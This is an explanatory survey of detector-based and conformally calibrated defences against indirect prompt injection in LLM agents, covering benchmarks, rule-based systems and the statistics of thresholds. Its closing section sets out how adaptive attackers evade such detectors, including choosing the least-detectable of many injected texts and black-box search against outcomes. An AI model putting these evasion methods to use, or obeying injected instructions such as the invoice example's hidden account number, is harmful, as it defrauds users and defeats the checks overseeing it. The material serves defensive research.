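# Adaptive attacks on conformal and detector-based defences for LLM agents, and how those defences hold up under transfer and drift

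## What are detectors and calibrated thresholds for LLM agents?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model acts through software tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or move money. Much of the text it reads comes from people the user doesn't know. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, and the model may carry them out as though the user had typed them. Some defences use a detector, which is a model or rule that scores a piece of text, or a value the agent is about to use, for how likely it is to carry an attack. The defence blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Defenders can set that threshold by judgement, or they can calibrate it, which means choosing it from labelled past cases so that the defence meets a stated error rate.

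Suppose a user tells an agent to pay an invoice that has arrived by email. The email contains the amount due and a line of hidden text with a different account number, and the agent pays the right amount to the wrong person. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case, which is a good example because so little about the payment looks odd. The user did ask for a payment, the agent picked the proper tool, and only the account number is wrong.

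A language model cannot dependably notice injected instructions on its own. It works directly on text and lacks a formal means of telling instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Databases once had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into search boxes. Engineers fixed the structure of the query before inserting the user's words, so that a parser could never mistake those words for a command (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*). Natural language has no formal grammar that would enforce this separation, so the defence has to come from something placed around the model.

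### Tool calls, fields and roles

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which most agents run. The application sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming one tool and the values to pass to it. The application decides whether to run the call. If it runs the call, it appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. In the invoice case, the first call fetches the email, and its result brings the hidden text into the conversation. The second call makes the payment.

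Each named value in a call is a field. The payment has an account field and an amount field, and a call that sends an email has a recipient, a body and perhaps an attachment. Fields differ in what they decide, and Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, sort them into six roles:

| Role | What the field decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| target | where the action goes | recipient, web address, bank account |
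| credential | which secret the action uses | password, API key |
| command | what the tool executes | shell command, database query |
| selector | which object the tool picks out | a filter on a list of files |
| control | how the tool behaves | an option that changes its mode |
| content | what text the action carries | message body, summary |

Roles matter because the same untrusted text can be acceptable in one field and dangerous in another. Suppose the user also wants a summary of the invoice emailed to an accountant. The body has to come from the invoice, but the recipient should come from the user, with no influence from the invoice. Fan and colleagues give a small proof of this using two runs. In one, outside text fills only the body, and in the other it fills the recipient as well. A monitor that checks only whether outside text influenced the call can't distinguish the two runs,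 so it either blocks the honest email or allows the hijacked one.

Sorting fields into these roles is harder in practice, because a field named "query" may hold content in one tool, a selector in another and something close to a command in a third. When Fan and colleagues had software assign roles on 20 real tools, it was right 87.1% of the time. Content fields can also do harm. An attacker who controls only the body of an email can still put a false claim or a phishing link in it, and a check on the recipient will pass that email.

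### Where a detector can sit

An input detector scores text before the model reads it. In an agent loop, it checks tool results before they enter the conversation. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard and a classifier from the security company ProtectAI, which is a small language model trained to recognise injected instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues attached ProtectAI's classifier to an agent running GPT-4o, had it score the output of every tool call, and stopped the agent whenever it flagged something. It raised so many false alarms that the agent finished markedly fewer of its ordinary tasks. That test covered only one classifier, in 2024, but detection may be difficult because honest text can also contain instructions. An invoice, for example, contains instructions to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date.

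A field detector scores each argument of a tool call separately, after the model proposes the call and before the application runs it. The attack may already have influenced the model by then, but the scores identify which field contains the suspicious value, so the defence can apply strict checks to an account number without restricting the message body.

The field detector that Rahman and colleagues propose for deployment is a provenance score, a rough estimate of where a value came from. For a field with value *x*,

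score(*x*) = similarity(*x*, untrusted content) − similarity(*x*, user's prompt),

after which they shift and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1. A high score means that the value resembles the outside text more than it resembles anything the user wrote. The defence allows the field when its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise it puts back a trusted value if it has one, and if it has none it withholds the field or passes the decision to someone else.

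If the user typed the supplier's account number into the request, the genuine number matches the prompt and scores low, while the attacker's number appears only in the email and scores high. But users seldom type account numbers. If the request was just "pay the invoice", the genuine number also appears only in the untrusted email, and the score does little to separate the two because it measures resemblance to a source.

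Rahman and colleagues report roughly what one would expect, a useful but weak signal. On target fields, the score reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.71, which means a randomly chosen tampered field has about a 71% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A comparison score that used the attacker's actual text reached 0.93, but no defender would have that text.

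### Error rates and calibration

A detector can miss an attack or flag a harmless input. The invented counts below describe 1,000 runs of the invoice agent, with an input detector checking one email per run.

| | Detector blocks | Detector allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email carries an attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Email is harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector blocks, here 45 of 900, or 5%. The false negative rate is the share of attacks that it allows, here 10 of 100, or 10%. For a defence that works on fields, the counterpart of the false positive rate is over-intervention, the share of harmless fields that the defence blocks or changes.

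The attack success rate, by contrast, is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ten malicious emails got past the detector, but the model may not follow the instructions in all of them. If it diverts the payment in six of those runs, the attack success rate is 6 in 100, or 6%. This rate depends on both the model and the detector, so switching to a model that ignores injected text more often can lower it even if the detector misses just as many attacks.

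Error rates also don't account for how rare attacks are, so a false positive rate that looks modest on a benchmark can be too high for an office. In the table, two alarms in three are genuine. If only one email in a thousand carried an attack and both error rates stayed the same, the detector would raise more than fifty false alarms for every real one.

Lowering the threshold blocks more of everything, so fewer attacks get through but more legitimate invoices are blocked. Raising it does the opposite. To calibrate the threshold, the defender collects past cases, labels each one as tampered with or clean, runs the detector on all of them, and chooses the most permissive threshold that keeps the harm let through within an acceptable rate. Calibration does not improve the detector itself. Even a useless detector can meet a strict limit on missed attacks by blocking nearly everything, which results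 in over-intervention.

A defender can compute the provenance score without knowing anything about attacks, but someone must label which past fields an attacker altered before the defender can calibrate a threshold for the score. The defender must also assume that future cases will resemble the labelled ones. Under that assumption, conformal risk control, the calibration rule that Rahman and colleagues use, bounds the expected rate of harm. An adaptive attack is one designed or selected against the particular defence in place, in an attempt to make that assumption false.

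### Two benchmarks

Most of the measurements in this field come from two public collections of simulated attacks. The older, *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions aim to cause direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 aim to steal private data and send it to the attacker. Each test starts partway through a run, as if the agent had already made the correct first tool call, and gives the agent a result that contains the attack. A direct attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool, while data theft succeeds only if the agent both fetches the data and sends it to the attacker. *InjecAgent* leaves malformed outputs out of its main success rate, because an agent that fails to produce a valid call has not resisted the attack.

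AgentDojo is closer to how a working agent operates. Tool calls change the state of its simulated applications, and the agent must plan and carry out whole tasks while the data it retrieves contains attacks. There are 97 user tasks in four suites (workspace, Slack, travel and banking), each with its own tools and attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in its suite gives 629 security cases. The banking suite contains the invoice problem almost exactly. One user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Code checks the final state of the simulated bank to decide whether the user or the attacker succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

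Both collections include attack texts that their makers wrote before any particular defence existed. AgentDojo lets researchers add their own attack texts, and Debenedetti and colleagues say they do not intend it as a fixed test.

### Defences that follow fixed rules

A system can record where each value came from and apply fixed rules about what values of that origin may do, instead of using a detector to estimate how suspicious each value looks. Such defences are deterministic, so given the same labels they always reach the same decision, however persuasive the injected text is. Rahman and colleagues grant that these systems can give strong guarantees, but object that they offer no adjustable limit on harm and no statistical estimate of what still gets through.

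CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) takes its plan from the user's request alone, so hidden text in an invoice, for example, cannot add a step. It writes the plan in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it, tagging each value with its origin and permitted readers and checking those tags at every tool call (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, against 84% for an undefended agent. Fan and colleagues measured a much larger drop when they ran CaMeL on other models. With GPT-4o-mini, it finished 30.9% of tasks, against 59.8% for the undefended agent.

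FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or confidential. It keeps untrusted results in sealed variables, which the model can pass along without reading, and checks a policy before each consequential call. With the policies switched on, no genuine attack succeeded in their AgentDojo tests. But many banking tasks, like the invoice, require the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the policy forbids the payment once the model has read an untrusted file. FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for an agent with no defence.

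PACT, from Fan and colleagues, attaches the rules to the role of each field. It tracks the origins of each value across successive calls and checks them against what the role permits, so a web page may supply an email's body but not its recipient. Fan and colleagues present this as an advance on CaMeL and FIDES, which they say check each call as a whole. That is only partly fair to FIDES, because Costa and colleagues describe a policy that requires a trusted recipient but allows an untrusted message, although the policies in their AgentDojo tests did not check arguments.

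When Fan and colleagues gave PACT perfect information about origins, it made no mistakes on 17 purpose-built scenarios. On AgentDojo, where software had to infer the origins, it stopped every attack on the three strongest models they tried and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of ordinary tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL. Its weakness is the inference, which identified origins correctly 77.4% of the time on the 20 real tools and relies on a language model's classification for ambiguous arguments. PACT's final rule is fixed, but it acts on estimated origins, so the two families are less distinct than their descriptions suggest.

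Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested both kinds of defence on the same tasks, using two small open models and 156 attacked runs for each pairing of model and defence. With a defence that marked untrusted text for the model and added a detector, the smaller model followed the attacker's instructions in 12% of runs and the larger one in none. A rule-based monitor that permitted only what the task required let through 1.3% of attacks on the smaller model and 7.7% on the larger, so neither defence was better on both models. The attacks were fixed in advance, so these figures do not cover an attacker who studies the defence first.

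## What does a calibrated threshold guarantee, and for which quantity?

Suppose the company that runs the invoice agent says it has calibrated its detector to 1%. This could mean that the detector blocks at most 1% of genuine account numbers, that at most 1% of the account numbers the agent uses are fraudulent, or that at most 1% of attempted frauds get past the detector. Each of these needs a different calibration, and a defence can meet one while failing badly on another.

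### Counting false alarms or counting missed attacks

The simplest calibration uses only harmless cases. The defender scores a collection of them and puts the threshold high enough that few of them exceed it. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, did this for email filters. For each new email, they count how many of *n* legitimate calibration emails scored at least as high, and compute

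p = (count + 1) / (n + 1).

They flag the email if p is at or below the false positive rate they will accept. With their 2,000 calibration emails and a rate of 1%, the filter flags a new email only if at most 19 calibration emails scored at least as high. As long as new legitimate emails resemble the old ones, the filter flags at most 1% of them on average.

This calculation uses no malicious emails, so the bound does not limit missed attacks. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that they do not guarantee a detection rate, and the rate varied widely between filters. They calibrated three filters on the same emails to a 1% false-alarm limit, and all three stayed below it in testing. A fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model, caught 99.5% of the phishing and spam, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 87.5%, and GPT-4o caught 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores across the whole collection,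 so there were few possible thresholds, and the one that met the limit was far more lenient towards suspicious emails than the limit required.

Conformal risk control lets the defender choose which mistake to count. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) define a loss, a number measuring how badly the system did on one case, and bound its expected value on a new case. If the loss is 1 whenever the filter flags a harmless email and 0 otherwise, their method reduces to the calibration on harmless scores described above. Rahman and colleagues instead set the loss to 1 when the defence allows a field that an attacker has altered. That choice limits the attacks that get through but not over-intervention.

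### The conformal risk control rule

The defender collects *n* past fields and labels each as altered by an attacker or clean. For any threshold τ, an allowed violation is an altered field that scores at or below τ. The rule is to choose the largest τ for which

(allowed violations + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the risk budget, the highest violation rate the defender will accept.

Suppose a defender has 199 past account numbers, 60 of them fraudulent, and a budget of 2%. The number of allowed violations plus one can be at most 4, so the rule tolerates three. If the four lowest scores among the fraudulent numbers were 0.21, 0.34, 0.38 and 0.45, the defender sets the threshold just below 0.45, which would have let three fraudulent numbers through and blocked the other 57. The 139 genuine numbers affect this choice only by adding to *n*.

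The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. The proof that Angelopoulos and colleagues give is short, and the same numbers illustrate it:

1. Add the new account number to the 199 old ones, and suppose for a moment that someone knows all 200 labels. That person could pick the most permissive threshold that allows at most four violations among the 200, which is 2%.
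2. The defender doesn't know the new label. The "+ 1" in the rule treats the new number as a violation that gets through, which is the worst case, so the defender's threshold is never more permissive than the one chosen with full knowledge.
3. A lower threshold can't let more violations through, so it is enough to bound the risk at the threshold chosen with full knowledge.
4. That threshold depends on the 200 numbers as a group, whatever their order. Under exchangeability, the new number is equally likely to be any of the 200, and at most four of them are allowed violations. The chance that it is one of those four is therefore at most 4 in 200, or 2%.

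Step 3 needs the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever budget the defender chose. Raising a threshold on a score only allows more fields, so the property always holds for such a threshold. Exchangeability is much harder to secure, because an attacker who has studied the detector has no reason to write emails like those in the calibration set.

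The rule also leaves little of the budget unused. The expected violation rate is at most 2/(n + 1) below α if the cases are independent, the scores are continuous, and there are enough violations to reach the budget at all. With 199 fields, the gap is at most one percentage point.

### How many labelled cases a guarantee needs

With n labelled fields, the smallest budget a defender can certify is 1/(n + 1), because that much remains on the left-hand side of the rule even when the threshold lets no violations through. With five labelled fields, that minimum is 16.7%. A 1% budget needs at least 99 labelled fields, and a 0.1% budget needs at least 999. A defender who wants a stricter budget than the data support has to collect more labelled fields or block every field of that kind.

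With enough data, a defender can make the budget very small, and the rule then behaves like a fixed one. It blocks every field that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring altered field in the calibration set. Rahman and colleagues use this limit to connect their method to systems such as FIDES, but how well the connection holds depends on the detector. An altered field still gets through if it scores lower than every altered field in the calibration set.

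The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the defender might have collected. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that exceeds the budget for as long as it stays in use. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied their rule to a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp that the model misses. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a good many of those divisions must have exceeded 10%.

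A defender who wants assurance about the particular threshold in use can apply a Clopper-Pearson bound. This is the highest true violation rate that remains plausible, at a chosen level of confidence, given the number of violations seen in *n* independent cases. The calculation is easiest when there were none. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no violations in *n* cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

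(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

To certify a violation rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the defender needs 299 cases without a violation, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. For a limit of 0.1%, *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates the number as 2,995 for detectors of machine-written text.

A single violation raises the limit considerably. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates the limits at 90% confidence. For 300 cases, the limit is 0.8% with no violations, 1.3% with one and 3.1% with five. For the 199 account numbers and a 2% budget, the average guarantee allowed three violations. At 95% confidence, the limit is 1.5% with no violations but above 2% with one, so the defender would have to move the threshold from just below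 0.45 to just below 0.21 and would block every genuine number that scored in between.

Choosing a threshold and testing it on the same data normally invalidates such a bound. Rahman and colleagues avoid this by considering the fixed threshold at which the true violation rate first exceeds the budget. The chosen threshold can be unsafe only if it lies at or beyond that point, which happens only when the sample contains unusually few violations there. A Clopper-Pearson bound limits the chance of such a sample. To cover several groups of fields at once, Rahman and colleagues divide the permitted chance of error equally among the groups. With three groups and 95% confidence overall, each group would need 408 cases without a violation instead of 299.

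All these counts assume independent cases. *Two Conformal Constructions* warns that the counts can be invalid when cases share an author or their prompts derive from one another. AgentDojo's cases are similarly related, because it pairs each attacker goal with many user tasks. Rahman and colleagues also count every field in a run, although fields from one run may be correlated. When runs contain several fields of the same role, they recommend counting each run once and recording a violation if the defence allowed any altered field of that role. Correlation affects their own data less than it might, because each run had at most one attacked field per role.

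In their comparison at a 1% budget, they observed no target violations with their own method on any of the six models. But they tested on a single held-out portion of the data, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limits were as high as 2.1%, so that test alone could not confirm that the method meets the 1% budget.

### One budget for all fields or one for each role

So far, the account numbers have had their own calibration set. A defender could instead pool all the fields from all calls to get more data, and set a single threshold. Suppose an agent fills in 1,000 fields, 120 of which are targets, and the defender holds the overall violation rate to 1%, which allows ten violations. If all ten are in target fields, the violation rate for targets is 10 in 120, or about 8%.

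More generally, the overall violation rate is the sum of p × V(r) across roles, where *p* is a role's share of all fields and V(r) is its violation rate. An overall budget of α therefore guarantees only that V(r) is at most α/p. In the data that Rahman and colleagues collected, targets made up about 12% of fields (6% to 21%, depending on the model). The 8% is an upper bound, but an attacker who wants money has good reason to concentrate on the fields that determine where it goes.

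The clearest example comes from InjecAgent, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The defence allowed every attacked target field, yet it stayed within its overall budget of 10% because only 2.9% of all fields were violations that got through. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the violation rate in target fields was 10.5% under the same overall budget. Separate thresholds for each role reduced target violations to zero in both cases.

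The GPT-4o result may overstate the problem because it comes from a single split of the data and from the comparison score that has access to the attacker's text. In a separate analysis over 20 splits, Rahman and colleagues put the rate at 5.0%. The comparison is also between a 10% overall budget and a 1% budget for targets, so some of the difference comes from the looser budget.

A defender could compensate by tightening the overall budget to α × p. At p = 0.12, an overall budget of 0.12% guarantees 1% for targets. Rahman and colleagues prove that a defence that receives only scores and overall losses cannot do better. They construct two streams of calls with identical scores and overall violation rates. The attacker alters only message bodies in one stream and only target fields in the other. The defence can't distinguish the streams, so to protect targets it must be just as strict when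 the attacker never alters them, which blocks more honest calls.

Four kinds of single threshold, some of which gave more weight to rare or risky roles, each exceeded the 1% target budget on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%. Role-specific thresholds kept the rate between 0.0% and 0.3%, but the agent completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of its tasks, compared with up to 43% under some of the single thresholds.

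Each separate threshold needs its own calibration data. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% budget on the average guarantee. They contained far fewer credentials, at most 22 and sometimes none. Averaged over the 20 splits, the smallest budget that Rahman and colleagues could certify for credentials ranged from 6.7% on GPT-4o to 63.6% on Qwen2.5-7B.

They therefore pool credentials with targets and commands and set one threshold for the combined group, which is large enough for a 1% budget on every model. But the guarantee then covers only the group's average, which is the problem separate thresholds were meant to solve. If credentials made up 5% of the group, a 1% budget for the group would permit a violation rate of up to 20% for credentials. No credential violations occurred in testing, but the six models together supplied only about 91 credential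 fields, enough to support an upper limit of about 3% on the credential violation rate at 95% confidence.

### Calibrating actions and whole runs

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a threshold for whole actions. It supervises an agent that taps, types and swipes on a phone. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action, and the defence carries out the action if the score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, another model decides whether to ask the user, make the agent reconsider or stop. The loss is 1 if the defence carries out a harmful action.

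Feng and colleagues say a 1% budget means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula guarantees something weaker, because it divides by all the actions the agent proposes, including those the defence stops. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the defence carries out 400, of which ten are harmful. The defence meets its budget because ten is 1% of the proposed actions, but 2.5% of the actions it carried out were harmful.

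Staying within a budget also doesn't show that a defence has reduced harm. On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA had a harm rate of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, an undefended agent. But CORA scored 79.8% on whether it intervened correctly over a whole task, while AutoGLM scored 44.4%. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent can have a low harm rate because it does very little, so the harm rate alone is a poor way to compare the two.

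Single-step guarantees also give weaker protection over longer runs. Li (2026) explains in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* that if each of K steps fails with a probability of at most α, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as K × α. With ten steps at 1% each, up to one run in ten could include a failure. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability allowed for the whole run equally among its steps. Holding a ten-step run to 1% means limiting each step to 0.1%, which requires at least 999 labelled cases per step. The correction can be stricter than necessary because steps often fail on the same difficult inputs. Li found an average correlation of 0.30 between failures at the two stages of a system that detects network intrusions and then identifies the type of attack.

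Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, calibrate on whole runs instead. They score the risk of each step between 0 and 1 and combine the scores as

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − s_T),

so that one bad step is enough to make the whole run look risky. Steps scoring 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, for example, give a run score of about 0.6. The loss counts a failure at any step of a run that the defence accepts, and the threshold then follows from the same rule, with runs in place of fields. Exchangeability has to hold only between runs. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, which suits agents, because a malicious email read early on can affect everything that follows.

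Calibrating on the final answer alone can miss failures earlier in the run. Opoku and Banahene tested this with questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and made the right passage harder to find after they had set the thresholds. With a target of 8%, calibration on final answers accepted failed runs 31.7% of the time. Calibration on whole runs accepted almost none, but it intervened in 68% of runs, compared with 45% for calibration on final answers. No attacker was involved in these failures, and the basic guarantee did not cover the changed conditions. They propose a separate adjustment for such drift.

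Under a run budget, a run that sent money to a thief counts the same as one that cited the wrong passage, unless the defender builds the difference in harm into the loss. Rahman and colleagues' guarantee for a field budget covers only the values in fields, so it does not apply when an attacker makes the agent choose the wrong tool, skip an action or make calls in the wrong order. It also doesn't cover leaks through low-risk fields. Rahman and colleagues regard calibration by role and by run as complementary.

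### When attacks are rare

The violation rate V(r) counts the altered fields that get through as a share of all fields in a role, including clean ones. The attack-conditional violation rate V_att(r) counts them as a share of attacked fields only. Since a clean field can't be a violation,

V(r) = π(r) × V_att(r),

where π(r) is the share of the role's fields that an attacker has attacked. In the example with 199 account numbers, three of the 60 fraudulent ones got through. V is 3 in 199, or 1.5%, while V_att is 3 in 60, or 5%.

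The rarer attacks are, the less a fixed limit on V restricts them:

| Share of fields attacked (π) | Highest V_att that a 2% budget permits |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% or less | 100% |

If 1% of account numbers are fraudulent, a defence that lets every fraudulent one through has a violation rate of 1%, half the 2% budget. With 1,000 labelled account numbers, ten of them fraudulent, the calibration rule permits up to 19 violations. It selects the largest threshold within that limit, which here allows every account number and so turns the defence off.

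This does not happen in Rahman and colleagues' results, because their simulated attacks hit 85% to 94% of target fields, depending on the model, which makes the two rates nearly equal. Role-specific thresholds kept both rates at or below 0.4% on every model, while V_att reached 5.5% with a single threshold for all fields. Rahman and colleagues warn that a single threshold could hide missed attacks where attacks are rare, but the same arithmetic applies to a budget for one role.

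*Confidently Wrong* (2026) finds the same dilution in calibration error, which measures how far a detector's stated probabilities are from how often it is right. Prompt Guard 2, a later version of Meta's detector, had a low error of 0.062 on one collection of harmful injections and harmless inputs. On the attacks alone, its error was 0.907, close to the worst possible. The harmless inputs outnumbered the attacks, so the average hid the detector's confident mistakes.

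The defender can fix this with label-conditional calibration, which applies the rule only to attacked fields. In the example, these are the 60 fraudulent account numbers. With a 2% budget, the number of allowed violations plus one, divided by 61, must be at most 0.02, so the rule allows no violations and the threshold falls to just below 0.21. This guarantees that, on average, at most 2% of attacked account numbers get through, however rare attacks become.

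A guarantee conditioned on attacks needs a great deal of attack data. A 1% budget requires at least 99 attacked fields in a role, or about 300 for the guarantee to hold with 95% confidence. In an office where 1% of account numbers are fraudulent, someone would have to label roughly 10,000 account numbers to find 99 fraudulent ones. Defenders are likely to use simulated attacks instead, and then the guarantee applies only to real attacks that resemble the simulated ones. The guarantee holds even if attacks become more or less common, but only if the kinds of attack stay the same.

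A defender might also want to limit false alarms. The scores of clean fields determine the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms acceptable, and the scores of attacked fields determine the highest threshold that keeps missed attacks acceptable. If the first threshold is above the second, no threshold satisfies both limits, and only a better detector will help. This often happens with the provenance score. With a 2% budget for targets, Rahman and colleagues found that using this score blocked or changed 8% to 26% of clean fields, depending on the model.

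### How Rahman and colleagues ran their experiments

The experiments used six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Agents built on these models were recorded under attack on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, and each defence was then applied to the recorded tool calls without rerunning the models. In most experiments, the recordings were randomly split into calibration and test sets 20 times and the results were averaged. The usual budget for targets was 1% when calibration and test conditions matched and 2% when they differed.

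Replaying recordings makes the results easy to reproduce and isolates the effect of the threshold. But it can't show what an agent would do after the defence blocks a call. The agent could find a safe way to finish the task or try the attacker's account number again in another call. The 20 divisions also reuse the same recordings, so the spread in their results reflects how the recordings were divided, not how much new runs would vary.

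In these experiments, Rahman and colleagues tested simplified versions of the rival defences PACT, FIDES and CaMeL. They gave them the same detector so that the comparison would depend on how finely each one controls a call. Their version of PACT, for example, applies a fixed score threshold to each argument but, unlike the real system, does not track origins. Poor results for these simplified versions are therefore weak evidence against the real systems.

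They measure usefulness in two ways. Abstain utility is the share of tasks completed when the defence rejects any call with a flagged field. Revert utility is the share completed when the defence replaces the flagged value with a trusted one and lets the call proceed. Averaged over the six models, using the provenance score, the results were:

| Defence | Abstain utility | Revert utility |
|---|---|---|
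| None | 35.1% | 35.1% |
| Imitation of CaMeL | 22.0% | 27.2% |
| Imitation of FIDES | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Imitation of PACT | 27.2% | 32.3% |
| Conformal, one threshold for all fields | 27.4% | 35.0% |
| Conformal, separate thresholds by role | 9.9% | 25.2% |

Role-specific thresholds have the lowest utility on both measures. The 25.2% also depends on the defence having a trusted value to put back. In the invoice case, it would have none unless it had access to a supplier record.

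## What does an attacker gain by knowing the detector and its threshold?

An attacker who can learn something about the detector can write many versions of the invoice email and send the one most likely to pass. How much this helps depends on what they can find out before sending it.

### Levels of attacker knowledge

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can optimise |
|---|---|
| A fixed attack, written without this defence in mind | Nothing about this defence |
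| A similar detector to practise on | The score on the substitute |
| Allow-or-block outcomes from the real system | The number of successes over repeated live attempts |
| The score | The choice of candidate, before sending anything |
| The score and the threshold | The effect of the attack, among candidates that will pass |
| The detector's weights | The wording itself, guided by how each change moves the score |

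The attacks supplied with AgentDojo and InjecAgent belong in the first row. They may be persuasive, but they would suit a particular detector only by chance.

A substitute detector helps an attacker to the extent that it ranks candidates in the same order as the real one. The two can use different scales, because the attacker only needs to know which candidate looks least suspicious. Practising on the substitute is as good as seeing the real score if the two rankings match perfectly, and no better than choosing at random if they are unrelated.

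*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated attacker for the third row. It has no access to the model or the detector, and no information about which defence is in place. It puts a candidate text where the agent will read it, then counts how many of several user requests end with the agent doing what the attacker wanted. A count is more useful than a single outcome because one success could be luck. A separate language model uses the ranked candidates to diagnose the defence and write the next candidate. Because the real defence affects every count, the search adapts to it even if the diagnosis is wrong. Ma and colleagues assume that attackers can see their successes but not their failures. This fits the invoice case, where the thief knows when money arrives.

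The strongest attacker that Rahman and colleagues consider has several prompts that work and sends the least detectable one. Choosing that prompt requires the detector's score or a good substitute. They assume this attacker can't alter the calibration data or the model's weights, and they exclude gradient-based attacks.

Access to a detector's weights gives an attacker a limited advantage. The attacker can compute a gradient, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in the input, and use it to steer a text towards a low score instead of trying versions blindly. But in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider gradient attacks on language models still unreliable, because words can't change by small amounts and slight rewording can shift a model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known method needs 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to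 optimise a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, which need only scores or outcomes.

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. This assumption is standard in computer security, because the test should measure the defence's strength, not one attacker's limits. It is also realistic for many input detectors. Meta publishes the weights of Prompt Guard, for example, so anyone can compute its score for a draft email.

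The provenance score is harder to compute in advance, even though its formula is public. Half of the formula compares the field with the user's prompt, which the attacker normally can't see. The attacker would have to guess likely requests, such as "pay the invoice", and rank candidates by their average score across those guesses.

### Choosing the best of several candidates

Selection breaks exchangeability even if the attacker invents nothing new. In the label-conditional example, the defender set the threshold just below the lowest score among the 60 fraudulent account numbers. Suppose that the attacker's candidates come from the same distribution as those 60, that every candidate that passes works, and that no two scores are equal.

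An attacker who draws one candidate and sends it gets through only if it scores lower than all 60. Each of the 61 scores is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is 1 in 61, or 1.6%, which is within the 2% budget. If the attacker draws ten candidates and sends the lowest-scoring one, ten of the 70 scores are the attacker's, so the chance rises to 10 in 70, or 14%. With 100 candidates, it is 100 in 160, or 63%.

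The conformal guarantee assumes that a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. An attacker who draws ten typical candidates and sends the one with the lowest score breaks this assumption, because the chosen score is more likely to rank low.

A similar calculation works for any fixed threshold τ. Let *q* be the share of candidates that both work and score below τ. One candidate fails with probability 1 − q, and *k* independent candidates all fail with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. The attacker therefore finds at least one that succeeds with probability

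1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

At q = 2%, this is about 18% for ten candidates and 87% for 100. It passes one half at 35.

A label-conditional budget limits *q*, the attacker's chance of success with a single random candidate. To hold a best-of-100 attacker to 2%, the defender would have to reduce *q* to about 0.02%. Given the 1/(n + 1) minimum, this would take about 5,000 labelled attacks, unless the calibration set already contained attacks selected in the same way.

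The formula also applies to an attacker who knows nothing about the detector and sends all *k* emails. But at q = 2%, that attacker will fail 49 times on average before the first success, and each blocked email could raise an alarm. An attacker with copies of the detector and the model can test the emails privately and send only one that worked.

### When candidates succeed or fail together

Drafts of the same email are unlikely to be independent. If all *k* are near-copies that pass or fail together, the attacker's chance stays at *q* however many they write. If the drafts differ so much that at most one can succeed in any given case, the chance is *kq*, which at *q* = 2% is 20% for ten drafts and 100% for fifty. The true figure lies between *q* and *kq*, so independence is not the worst case for the defender.

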